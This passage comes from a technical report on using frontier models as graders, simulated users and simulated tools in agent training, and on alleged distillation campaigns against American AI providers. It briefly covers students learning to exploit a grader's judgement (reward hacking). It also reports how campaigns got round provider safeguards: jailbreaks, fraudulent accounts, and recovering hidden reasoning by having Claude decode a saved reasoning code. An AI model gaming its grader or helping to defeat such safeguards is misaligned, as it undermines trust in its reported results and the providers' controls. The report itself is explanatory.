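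At the refund desk, a developer could combine these protections. The database check would catch an agent that convincingly tells the passenger it has refunded her but never calls the tool. For the rest, the grader could use the policy and the passenger's records to decide what a correct agent should do before it reads the rollout. A research report has no single right answer for the grader to commit to in advance. The nearest equivalent is a rubric written before the student starts, but the grader must still judge whether the report meets the criteria, and a student can learn to exploit that judgement too.

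## Frontier models as simulated users and tools

A grader needs a finished conversation to judge, and the student model can't hold one alone. In the refund example, the passenger knows things that aren't in the airline's database. Hiring people to play the passenger in tens of thousands of conversations would be expensive, and nobody could repeat those conversations exactly, so developers use a language model instead. Sometimes they use a second model to imitate the airline's software.

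### How a model plays the passenger

A user simulator is a language model with a prompt that the agent never sees. The prompt gives the simulated user's goal, the facts the user knows and when to reveal them, a persona, and a rule for ending the conversation. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) uses personas such as an impatient user who expects short answers. Its simulated conversations end when the simulator writes a special marker or after five user messages, a limit that covers 91 per cent of the real conversations in its data. The grader also sees the hidden goal, so it can judge whether the agent found out what the user wanted.

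Suppose the brief for the refund describes a passenger in a hurry who mentions her flu only if the agent asks. She gives her booking number and asks to cancel. The agent looks up the booking, finds the insurance and asks for her reason. She says she has the flu, as the brief states, and asks the agent to be quick. The agent lists the details and asks whether to go ahead. She says yes, the agent cancels, and the simulator writes the closing marker. If the agent had refused after her first message, the flu might never have come up.

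Yao and colleagues' τ-bench made this arrangement common. In the telecom tasks of its successor, τ²-bench, the customer also has tools, and the agent has to talk her through the steps of a phone repair that she must do herself. The benchmark has faults that matter if a developer trains on it. According to *J-tau* (2026), which presents a Japanese version, some tasks are unsolvable or have more than one correct outcome even after revisions.

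### Tools that a model imitates

In τ-bench, real code runs the airline's tools. A language model can imitate them instead by reading a tool's description and the agent's call, then writing a plausible reply. The developer needs no working software and can train an agent on any tool that someone can describe. This also avoids the cost, instability and privacy risks of calling live services millions of times.

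Small models can simulate tools. *CM2* (2026) describes the Generalist Tool Model, a simulator with 1.5 billion parameters that covers more than 20,000 tools. Its developers' paper, *GTM* (2025), uses it in place of real services during reinforcement learning. *ParaAgent* (2026) adds two safeguards to its own simulator, a model fine-tuned on recorded requests and responses. Rules first reject calls that name nonexistent tools or omit required parameters. The model then answers the valid calls, and a cache stores its answers for reuse.

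The main weakness of simulated tools is that their answers can contradict one another. A database records that the agent cancelled a booking, but a language model has to work this out from the conversation every time. *EnvSimBench* (2026), a test of whether models can replace real environments, cites earlier work in which accuracy fell as the number of interdependent changes grew. *Gecko* (2026) reduces the problem by giving the simulator a running summary of what earlier calls changed. Some error remains. A grader recognised 96.7 per cent of successful attempts when the tools were real and 91.3 per cent when they were simulated.

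Inconsistent tools also distort training. Suppose two attempts at the refund make the same lookup, and the simulated database shows insurance in one and none in the other. In the second attempt, the agent refuses the refund, correctly given what it read. If the grader expects a refund, the refusal gets no reward, and the agent learns to refuse less often in cases where it should refuse.

### A training ground with no real tools or users

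*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines generated tasks, simulated tools and users, and rubric rewards in a system called SynthAgent. All its models are open. Qwen3-235B wrote the tasks, tools and rubrics, and Qwen3-30B simulated the users and tools and did the grading. The students were Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters.

For each task, Qwen3-235B starts from a short description of a person, such as an engineer who maintains a database. It writes the steps that person would take, tools for those steps, and something the agent must not do, such as restarting the system. It then rewrites the task as a vague request and moves the decisive details into a brief for the simulated user. The agent might read only that a shop's checkout is failing again, while the user knows that a new version has just gone live.

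Lyu and colleagues hide these details because a request that spells out every step makes all attempts alike, and then the rewards don't differ. They show this with a bound on the size of the expected update, where $A$ is the advantage of an action $a$:

$$\left\lVert \mathbb{E}\left[A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)\right]\right\rVert \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left\lVert\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)\right\rVert^2}\;\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(A)}$$

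The right-hand side is close to zero if the advantage barely varies. The advantage varies when the agent has to find out what is missing, because the agent asks the useful question in only some attempts.

To keep the tools consistent, the simulator has a list of earlier calls and replies for each task. If a new call matches one on the list, the simulator repeats the stored reply. Otherwise it writes a new reply and adds it to the list. With 16 attempts of about ten calls each, the list can reach about 160 entries, but it averaged 30, so all of it fits in the simulator's prompt. The matching ignores anything that has changed since a reply was stored. If an agent looks up a booking, cancels it and looks it up again, the stored reply would presumably still show the booking as active.

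The reward combines two shares. Let $S$ be the share of subgoals the agent reached, and $Q$ the share of required questions it put to the user. $I$ is 0 if the agent did anything forbidden and 1 otherwise:

$$R = I \cdot \frac{S + Q}{2}$$

The agent that cancelled the flight without asking earns 0.56 under a weighted rubric, but 0 if the rubric forbids cancelling without the user's confirmation. An agent that completes two of four subgoals and then refuses without asking anything earns 0.25. Lyu and colleagues had Qwen3-235B attempt every task four times to see which subgoals were realistic, and dropped tasks in which it left too many steps undone.

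The finished set has 15,096 tasks with about four tools each, and writing each task took about 25,000 tokens. Lyu and colleagues added about 4,000 mathematics and search problems and trained with GRPO, without cloning first. The table gives success rates in per cent on the three parts of τ²-bench and the average on the multi-turn part of BFCL-V4, a newer version of the function-calling test BFCLv3.

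| Model | Airline | Telecom | Retail | BFCL-V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 15.0 | 8.8 | 32.5 | 28.1 |
| 8B, mathematics and search problems only | 22.0 | 26.1 | 38.2 | 37.9 |
| 8B, tool tasks with nothing hidden | 22.0 | 28.9 | 35.3 | 39.1 |
| 8B, full method | 34.5 | 38.2 | 57.2 | 42.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, no further training | 22.0 | 25.4 | 39.5 | 31.9 |
| 14B, full method | 40.0 | 44.7 | 58.6 | 45.1 |
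| Qwen3-235B, for comparison | 47.5 | 37.7 | 68.0 | 48.8 |

The 14B student scored close to the model that wrote its tasks and beat it on telecom. Part of the gain did not come from simulation, since training on mathematics and search problems alone raised the 8B student's telecom score from 8.8 to 26.1. Tool tasks in which the agent had nothing to ask the user added almost nothing more, so the simulated user and the hidden facts account for most of the remaining gain.

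Another open model, Kimi-K2, played the customers in the tests, and no people took part. Because the customers were not played by Qwen3-30B, the results show that the students had not merely adapted to that model. Lyu and colleagues also trained a student to imitate Qwen3-235B's own recordings of the tasks, and its gains on τ²-bench were much smaller.

### Simulated users are too easy to deal with

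Other studies use frontier models to simulate users. *UserRL* (2025) set up eight environments with simulated users and found that rewarding the whole conversation worked better than crediting each turn separately. Its agents also did well with simulators they had not trained with and, in some tests, with real people. According to *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), UserRL's reinforcement learning worked only after a first stage of cloning on about 5,000 GPT-4o trajectories. The results therefore reflect both imitation and reinforcement learning.

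A frontier model is trained to be helpful and clear, and it stays that way when it plays a customer. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on τ-bench by keeping GPT-5.5 as the agent and changing who played the user. The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with real people and 82.4 to 84.4 per cent of the time with three frontier models as users. With two small Qwen models that had no special training, its success rate was about 15 points lower than with real people.

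Phan and colleagues, most of them at Meta, then trained their own simulators with 4 and 9 billion parameters. They trained the models to write the human side of real conversations, and to reason before replying, using another dataset in which people had recorded why they sent each message. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for showing 13 awkward habits of real users, such as raising their standards as the conversation goes on or ignoring a request for clarification.

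On a test of behaviour over whole conversations, the 9B simulator scored 94.0 and Claude Opus 5, the best frontier model, scored 80.6. Several frontier models portrayed the right kind of person almost perfectly but fell short in how they gave out information. On that part of the test, Claude Opus 5 scored 69.5 and the 9B simulator scored 91.3.

Training with the 9B simulator also produced a better agent. Phan and colleagues trained one agent with GPT-5.5 as its user and another with the 9B model, then tested both with nine other simulators in eight environments. The agent trained with the 9B model averaged 29.5, and the one trained with GPT-5.5 averaged 26.1. The 9B-trained agent scored higher with all nine simulators, by 1.5 to 4.6 points. All nine were language models, so the result doesn't show how the agents would do with people.

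Suh and colleagues did test with 283 people, but their chat assistant had no tools. They trained copies of a 3B Qwen model, changing only the simulated user. The plainest simulated user was a 14B Qwen model told to act as a user. Two improved versions added a real person's opening message and then a persona. The last was the same 14B model fine-tuned on messages that people had sent to ChatGPT. Each participant got one of three kinds of writing task at random and picked a topic from a list. For at least five turns, they saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose the better one. A win rate of 50 per cent means that people had no preference.

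| Simulated user in training | Wins against the starting assistant, graded by models | Wins against the starting assistant, judged by people |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on an instruction | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Also begins with a real message | 59.9% | – |
| Also has a persona | 61.3% | – |
| Same, but a stronger 32B model | 63.3% | – |
| Fine-tuned on real messages, 14B | 68.4% | 58.1% |
| Fine-tuned on real messages, 32B | 75.0% | – |

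People saw no improvement in the assistant trained with the plain role-player, although its reward rose throughout training, but they preferred the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. The two assistants hardly differed on mathematics and coding, where an answer is right or wrong, and differed most on creative writing. The findings therefore apply most to tasks in which the user's reactions shape the result, which is partly true of handling a refund.

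### Users who leave things out

Real passengers also mumble, skip half of a question or lose the connection. Bao and colleagues imitated this without changing the simulator. They gave each sentence in the replies from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, a 20 or 40 per cent chance of being replaced with a marker for inaudible speech. The simulated user isn't told what went missing, just as a real customer may not realise she was inaudible.

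They trained Qwen models on the retail tasks of τ²-bench and on ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks for restaurants, hotels, trains and attractions. These are the success rates for the 4B model:

| User in training | τ²-bench, complete replies | τ²-bench, 40% masked | ToolWOZ, complete replies | ToolWOZ, 40% masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7 | 32.0 | 77.3 | 69.0 |
| Complete replies | 53.9 | 41.2 | 85.5 | 74.6 |
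| 40% masked | 47.1 | 39.2 | 85.9 | 74.8 |

Training with unclear users didn't make the agent better at serving them, and on τ²-bench it made the agent worse at serving clear ones. Mixing the two kinds of user or gradually increasing the masking didn't reliably help either. The τ²-bench test has only 34 tasks, so small differences there mean little, but the pattern also held on ToolWOZ.

The agent had difficulty knowing which details the task still needed. A prompt that warned it about incomplete replies made it ask five times as often, but success barely changed. Bao and colleagues then went back to 150 places in ToolWOZ conversations where a detail seemed to have been lost. Restoring the missing sentence raised success by 11 points. A single request to repeat it, made at that point, recovered 41 per cent of this gain (25 per cent on the 105 cases that passed a check), while asking after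 every masked reply recovered only 12 per cent.

Part of the fault lies in GRPO's single advantage for each rollout, which a useful question shares with a pointless repeated search. Bao and colleagues have the agent write down, before each action, what the task needs, what is missing and how it is filling the gap. Their method, STAGPO, groups turns from different attempts that reached the same situation, and adds a term for how the turn compares with its group:

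$$A_{i,t} = A_i + \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\gamma^{\,T_i-t}\,r_i - \bar{G}}{\sigma},\,-3,\,3\right)$$

$A_i$ is the usual advantage of rollout $i$, $r_i$ its reward, $T_i$ its last turn and $\sigma$ the spread of rewards for the task. $\bar{G}$ is the group's average of the discounted reward $\gamma^{T_i-t}r_i$, with $\gamma = 0.95$, so reaching the result sooner counts for more. At the refund desk, the method would compare all the turns at which the agent knew about the insurance but not the reason, and give more credit to those that led to a question than to those that led to a refusal.

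With this change, training with masked users began to help on ToolWOZ, where the 4B model reached 81.5 per cent, compared with 74.8 under GRPO. The lead on τ²-bench was 3.5 points, and much of it could be noise. The marker also makes the test easier than real customer service, because real customers don't flag what they leave out.

### Whether the simulator has to be a frontier model

A larger model apparently doesn't make a better tool simulator for training. When Lyu and colleagues replaced Qwen3-30B with Qwen3-235B as the tool simulator, the student did no better. The simulator mostly has to write replies in the right format and spot repeated calls.

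Results from Phan and colleagues and from Suh and colleagues both favour simulating users with smaller models trained on human messages. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, having a more capable model play the user brought no significant gain, but using a larger fine-tuned simulator did. Their explanation is that a more capable model writes more fluent messages but not more typical ones.

Size does matter when the simulator has complicated instructions. Teja, Talur and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows*, gave simulators 500 assignments with several bookings to make in order and fallbacks if one failed, such as trying five car models before giving up on a taxi. The share of assignments carried out exactly and in full was 25 per cent for a model with 32 billion parameters, 81 per cent for models with 70 to 235 billion, and 85 per cent for one with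 671 billion.

The way the agent reported its results also affected the simulator. Qwen3-235B completed 62.8 per cent of the assignments with an agent that reported only which task had succeeded or failed, and 92.8 per cent with one that repeated the details of each attempt. Teja and colleagues then had the simulator keep a written record of what it had tried and what to do next. This raised completion to 94 per cent for the middle group and 97 per cent for the largest model, but lowered it to 17 per cent for the 32B model. A simulator that strays from its instructions can make a good agent fail, and in training the agent then receives a low reward. All four models are open, so a developer can get this reliability without a closed model.

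A frontier model can still prepare the training data for a smaller user simulator. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to summarise what the user wanted in each of 135,901 real conversations with ChatGPT. For 238,636 user turns, Gemini also wrote what the user might have thought of the assistant's last reply, with a rating from 1 to 5. The researchers fine-tuned small Gemma models on the conversations and these notes. The resulting simulator writes its private opinion before each message, and its rating can serve as the reward, so the developer needs no separate grader.

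They used a 4B simulator to train a 1.5B Qwen assistant and measured the share of checklist items its answers satisfied, which started at 28.8 per cent. Training with a 4B model that only acted as a user, plus a separate 14B grader, raised this to 39.8, and training with the trained simulator and its own ratings raised it to 41.4. The difference is small, and Gemini also graded the test, which may favour a simulator that learned from Gemini's notes. The clearer benefit was that training without the separate grader took less than half the computation.

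Gemini supplied about 475,000 pieces of text, including 100,000 user goals for the training run. That is more than the estimated 165,000 customer lines in Zhao and colleagues' run, where GPT-4o took part in every conversation. But the simulator and the notes can be reused in any number of later runs without further calls to Gemini. The simulator is a distilled model in the narrow sense, but only for the part it learned from Gemini's notes. The assistant only reads the simulator's messages and learns from its ratings.

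### What a student takes from words it only reads

Let $h_t$ be the conversation so far, $a_t$ the agent's next message and $u(x_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$ the probability that the simulator answers with $x_{t+1}$. If we ignore tool results, the probability of a whole rollout is

$$P_\theta = \prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\; u(x_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

The simulator's part doesn't depend on the student's weights $\theta$, so it vanishes from the direction of the update:

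$$\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

Masking the simulator's words has the same effect. But $u$ still determines which conversations occur and how often, and so which of the student's habits earn a reward.

Suppose an agent approves a refund only if it has heard a valid reason, but never asks for one. If the simulated passenger mentions her flu unprompted in 90 per cent of conversations, the agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and learning to ask can add at most 10 points. If she mentions it unprompted in only 10 per cent, learning to ask can add up to 90 points. An overly helpful simulator therefore weakens the incentive to learn to ask, which the agent would need to do with real passengers.

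Suh and colleagues' results fit this account. On a 100-point scale, the assistant trained with the persona role-player scored one point lower than the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator when both talked to that role-player, and six points lower when both talked to a simulator that neither had trained with. The fine-tuned simulator improved the assistant's clarity, detail and cultural sensitivity, but did not significantly change the accuracy of its numbers and code.

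Some content can still cross over, because the agent may repeat the passenger's words in its own messages. Phan and colleagues pass on more, and do so deliberately. After each conversation, a coaching model reads the simulator's private thoughts and its next message, and writes a short note on how the agent could have replied better. A copy of the agent then rereads the reply with the note in view. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent gave to a token of its own reply, and $p'$ the probability that the copy gives it after reading the note. The extra training weight for that token is

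$$g = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(\log p' - \log p)}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the note counts. With $\beta = 1$ this equals $p'/(p'+p)$. If the note raises a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.4, the weight is 0.8, and if the note lowers it from 0.4 to 0.1, the weight is 0.2. The coaching raised the agent's average with the nine test users from 29.5 to 31.1.

This extra loss covers only text the agent wrote. If a frontier model simulated the user, the same procedure could turn its evaluation of each reply into training weights without training the agent on any text the frontier model wrote.

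## What developers have disclosed and what they are accused of

Academic groups usually name the model that wrote their tasks, graded the attempts or simulated the user, so that other researchers can repeat the work. Developers of the leading open models are often less specific. Evidence about them comes from their technical reports, accusations by the American companies whose models they used, and government statements. A developer's report is direct evidence, but it may leave out anything awkward. A provider such as Anthropic can count the requests it received but has to infer what a developer did with the replies. Governments publish their conclusions but little of the evidence behind them.

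### What the developers' own reports reveal

Zhipu, also called Z.ai, names two closed models in *GLM-5* (2026), its report on that model. For reinforcement learning on mathematics and science, it kept problems that its previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved but that stronger models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro could. The closed models helped to select the problems, by showing that each could be solved, but did not write them. Their solutions could also have been used as demonstrations. Zhipu had the student model attempt each problem 32 times. If the student solves a problem 2 per cent of the time, 32 attempts have a 48 per cent chance of including both correct and incorrect answers, compared with 15 per cent for eight attempts.

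Zhipu describes the other helpers only as language models or agents, so they could be its own GLM models or somebody else's. One drafts command-line tasks from real examples, an agent builds the container and the tests, and another agent looks for shortcuts that would let a student pass without doing the work. For web research, a language model extracts facts from more than two million pages and turns linked facts into questions. Zhipu drops any question that a model without tools answers correctly in at least one of eight tries. Judge models give yes-or-no rewards on the reasoning problems, and a mixture of rules and reward models scores general conversation. The only closed judge Zhipu names, OpenAI's o3-mini, grades search agents in evaluations. Zhipu chose it because open judges can be systematically biased and o3-mini agreed best with people. That is also a reason to use a closed grader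 in training, but it doesn't show that Zhipu did.

Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, reports in *Kimi K2* (2025) that it trained its model partly by having the model grade its own outputs against rubrics.

Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, released the weights of Inkling in July 2026. According to Raschka, who writes technical notes on new models, post-training began with supervised fine-tuning on data from open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5. Most of the post-training computation then went into reinforcement learning on synthetic and human-made environments, with more than 30 million rollouts. It is unclear which model wrote the synthetic environments. The synthetic data entry in the company's *Training Data Documentation* is a single sentence confirming that the company generates and uses such data.

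| Student | Helper's work | Helper | Whose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | Showing which problems are solvable | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and perhaps others | Closed |
| GLM-5 | Writing command-line and search tasks | Unnamed | Unknown |
| GLM-5 | Grading during reinforcement learning | Unnamed judges and reward models | Unknown |
| GLM-5 | Scoring each token the student writes, in the last training stage | Versions of GLM-5 saved after earlier stages | Own |
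| Kimi K2 | Grading against rubrics | Kimi K2 | Own |
| Inkling | Demonstrating, in the first fine-tuning | Kimi K2.5 and others | Open |
| Nemotron (Nvidia) | Demonstrating | Mostly Chinese open-weight models | Open |
| Olmo (Ai2) | Demonstrating | Several | Open and closed |
| Small Qwen models, in an Alibaba paper | Writing training material in languages other than Chinese | GPT-4, GPT-4o | Closed |

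The Alibaba paper, from April 2025, is one of more than 300 Chinese documents that Reuters reviewed. The Straits Times carried the review in November 2026 under the title *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The documents include academic papers, patents, recruitment notices and government papers, so much of what Reuters found was also self-disclosed. They describe researchers who used American models to answer questions, write code and solve hard problems, and companies that built software to automate the process.

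The projects that Reuters describes in detail mostly involve copying. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and trained Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. In February 2026, researchers from the same university and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several programming agents, then used the plans in training a smaller model to coordinate such agents. The Alibaba researchers scored responses to improve a training set, not to reward a student model's attempts.

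DeepSeek's disclosures are the hardest to interpret. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Mahmood cited DeepSeek's R1 paper as describing how external data improved the model's performance. External data could mean copied answers, verdicts or ordinary text.

### What the providers allege

Anthropic made its first detailed accusations in February 2026, when it attributed more than 16 million exchanges to three laboratories that it said had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its September report added more campaigns and larger numbers. An exchange is one request and its reply, so it could contain a whole solution to a programming problem or just a score, such as 0.5.

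| Company | Exchanges | Period | Copying that Anthropic describes | Grading or task work that Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Before February 2026 | Reasoning behind finished answers | Rubric-based grading for reinforcement learning |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | Before February 2026 | Tool use, coding, computer use, vision | None specified |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Before February 2026 | Coding agents, tool use | None specified |
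| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Replies to replayed customer sessions | Rebuilding environments, judging answers |
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | Reasoning transcripts for three Qwen versions | Help with reinforcement-learning environments |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | Reasoning behind answers to Moonshot's customers | None specified |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Captured reasoning transcripts | Judging outputs, writing tasks, solutions and tests |
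| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Reasoning behind answers to DeepSeek's customers | None specified |

All the figures are minimums. The most explicit allegation of the hybrid route involves the fewest exchanges, DeepSeek's 150,000. According to Anthropic, these were aimed at reasoning, rubric grading that made Claude a reward model, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions. If all of them had been verdicts, they would have covered one and a half runs like that of Wang and colleagues, which took about 98,000 verdicts from GPT-5, or half a per cent of Inkling's rollouts.

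They could still have mattered if DeepSeek used them to train a local reward model, as Zhang and colleagues did with roughly half a million ratings. Later use of that reward model would not appear in Anthropic's logs. Rubrics take even fewer requests. For example, Gunjal and colleagues needed only about 40,000.

Anthropic reports far larger numbers for Moonshot and MiniMax but does not mention grading for either. It says that when it released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. That fits collecting demonstrations better than grading, because changing the grader partway through a run changes what the rewards mean. But Anthropic does not specify which of the three laboratories wanted responses to copy and which wanted tasks for reinforcement learning. It could easily have counted a request for a coding task and its tests as "agentic coding".

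Most campaigns described in the September report targeted reasoning transcripts, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Providers hide or summarise this text because it is valuable for training. Anthropic says Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write its reasoning inside text tags, then turned the transcripts into data for supervised fine-tuning. The campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

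According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period. Claude's replies contain a code that stands for its hidden reasoning, and both companies saved the code, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into text. DeepSeek's July campaign was about eighty times the size of its February one, and Anthropic describes the July campaign only as extraction of reasoning.

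Zhipu allegedly replayed captured transcripts through Claude to clean them for training. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges through that cleaning system in ten days, and puts Zhipu's total for the same period at more than 3 million, most of it also cleaning. Anthropic says Zhipu also had Claude judge outputs and write tasks, solutions and tests, but gives no figure for this and says only that Zhipu "likely" used the results throughout its training. The alleged work dates from June and July, so it isn't evidence of who the unnamed helpers in February's *GLM-5* were.

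A frontier model used as a grader may still be part of a copying operation. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's researchers made hacking puzzles from public lists of software flaws, had another American laboratory's best model solve them, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions. If the solutions Claude graded highly then became training data, the student model was copying the other laboratory's model, and Claude's grades only determined which solutions it copied.

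Xiaomi's campaign was small, but Anthropic alleges that it produced data for both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Having Claude rebuild a developer's software environment from an old conversation is task generation if a student model later trains in that environment. Having Claude write both the developer's request and the model's reply produces a demonstration. It isn't user simulation, because Claude wasn't replying to a student model. None of the campaigns Anthropic describes includes a simulated user for a student model in training.

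The September report also names MiniMax and SenseTime but gives no count for either. Anthropic alleges that MiniMax set up a shell company that resells access to American models but not Chinese ones, and infers that the company's purpose is to collect customers' exchanges. SenseTime allegedly bought such transcripts. A laboratory could use them to train a student model to copy the answers, and could reuse the requests as practice tasks, but they don't contain grades for the student's own attempts.

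Other providers have published less. Google cited an attack that sent 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. Just Security reports that OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect outputs. In September, OpenAI accused actors linked to Moonshot of leading a campaign.

Anthropic attributes the campaigns with "high confidence", citing network addresses, request metadata, payment patterns and, for some, reports from other companies. It traced DeepSeek's February accounts to specific researchers. It has published the totals but not the logs, so outsiders can't check how it sorted requests by purpose. It also competes with the accused companies, and in the February post it used the findings to argue for limits on chip exports to China.

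### What governments say, and China's reply

In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that his memo described proxy accounts and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's restrictions. According to TechRadar, the State Department then asked diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, in a cable that mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

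The most detailed government document is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory that the National Security Agency, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued in September. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu) of taking billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since late 2024. They call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say the Chinese government likely knew.

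The agencies use the term "reinforcement learning" for three companies. They say Moonshot used American models to "distill SFT optimization, reinforcement learning (RL), software engineering, and math capabilities" (SFT is supervised fine-tuning). They say MiniMax distilled reasoning, RL, SFT and software engineering for its M2 model, and that Alibaba wanted, among other things, "integration of RL, SFT, and distillation capabilities". Reinforcement learning is a training method, not a skill that a company can copy from a model's answers, so the term is ambiguous here. It could mean that the frontier model graded attempts or wrote tasks. It could also mean that engineers asked it to write training software, or that they copied its answers about reinforcement learning. For Alibaba, the last two readings are at least as plausible as the first two, since Anthropic says Claude helped it with environments,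 development infrastructure and model design.

The agencies' list for DeepSeek includes supervised fine-tuning and "agentic functions" but not reinforcement learning, although DeepSeek is the company Anthropic explicitly accuses of using Claude as a reward model. The agencies may have worked from different evidence or applied their categories loosely.

Some of the attributions are also hard to reconcile with the dates. The NSA, CISA and FBI's entry on Moonshot lists fourteen models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and four from Google, and says that data from Claude Fable 5 helped to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Moonshot published *Kimi K3* (2026) on 27 July, which leaves a few weeks at most for that data to be collected and used. For DeepSeek, the agencies give a period from late 2024 to mid-2025 and name R1, which came out in early 2025, and V3 as the models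 that benefited. Yet their list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, after that period. DeepSeek kept updating V3, which may explain part of the mismatch. Moonshot's entry also includes GPT-oss-20b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download.

The Chinese embassy called the White House's claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. According to a US official cited by The Straits Times, Chinese officials at talks in Chengdu in July defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation for industry but do not instruct companies to distil American models. Alibaba, Meituan and Shanghai Jiao Tong University did not respond to Reuters' questions. Commentary from Fudan University describes the White House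 memo as an effort to keep access to frontier AI, and the competition around it, in line with American interests.

### Whether the volumes explain the models' progress

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disputed this and pointed to advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design as well.

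Nathan Lambert, an Ai2 researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, has made the most specific case for doubting how much distillation matters. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, written in response to the February accusations, he calls the effect of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. He thinks it extremely unlikely that DeepSeek used them to grade a live training run, because the access was spread over so many accounts. He takes Moonshot's and MiniMax's volumes more seriously. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, they come to 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in the supervised fine-tuning set for Olmo 3. That much data could meaningfully improve a model, but he doesn't regard it as crucial. Most of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into the student's own attempts, which no other model can supply.

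Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, extends the argument to the hybrid route. He writes that Chinese laboratories are not using the strongest models as teachers during reinforcement learning, because graders are messy, the gain would be small and the cost too high. The published figures on cost are less clear-cut. Wang and colleagues paid at most $1.80 for GPT-5 to grade a step of 1,024 rollouts. At that price, 30 million verdicts would cost about $53,000, which a large laboratory could easily afford. The cost would be many times higher with a more expensive grader, or for long programming rollouts, where the grader has to read far more text. His claim that the gain would be small fits the experiments with graders better.

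Lambert also says that the hardest part of building a training set today is often getting the prompts, especially those with carefully designed environments for later reinforcement learning. If so, the most important helper role is task writing, which takes few requests. Lambert has a stake in the debate because his group trains open models partly on data from closed ones, but he has also built the kind of training pipeline he describes.

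Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories, including the three accused in February. He attributes the copying to a shortage of good data. China has no equivalent of the American firms that pay engineers and consultants to label and evaluate data and sell the results to AI laboratories. He therefore thinks losing access to Claude would set the independent laboratories back only until a Chinese data industry developed. He expected laboratories inside large companies to need distillation much less, because they have data from the rest of the business. Three months later, however, Anthropic accused Alibaba, one such company, of the largest campaign it had identified.

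### How much of the alleged activity is the hybrid route

Anthropic's counts for February and September total about 206 million exchanges. The campaigns in which it describes Claude grading or writing tasks, apart from Alibaba's, account for just under 4 million, or 2 per cent. Grading and task writing in those campaigns make up a smaller share, perhaps 1 per cent of the total, because most of Zhipu's exchanges cleaned transcripts for copying. The main uncertainty is Alibaba's work on environments, which Anthropic does not count separately. Even 2 per cent of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would be about 3 million, as many as most of the other campaigns combined.

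Counting exchanges also understates how much training a developer can get from task writing. A laboratory that spent ten exchanges on each of 50,000 tasks would use 500,000 exchanges, a third of one per cent of Alibaba's total, and would have a collection as large as SWE-smith's. The student could then make millions of attempts at those tasks without another request to Claude. Copying allows similar reuse. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because the result of one expensive query can be used repeatedly. A grader's verdict is less reusable, because it applies to one attempt by a student that has since changed, unless the developer trains a local reward model on it.

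By volume, most of what Anthropic describes is the copying of reasoning and answers. DeepSeek's rubric grading is the only case where it explicitly describes Claude as a reward model for reinforcement learning. Zhipu and Xiaomi could have used Claude's judgments to reward a student model's attempts or to select text for it to copy, and the February accounts of Moonshot and MiniMax don't separate requests for solutions from requests for tasks. The prompts would resolve much of this uncertainty. A request for a grade contains the text to be graded, so a provider could check whether that text came from the laboratory's own student model, and a request for a task looks different from a request for its solution.

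## Whether this transfers more capability than copying trajectories

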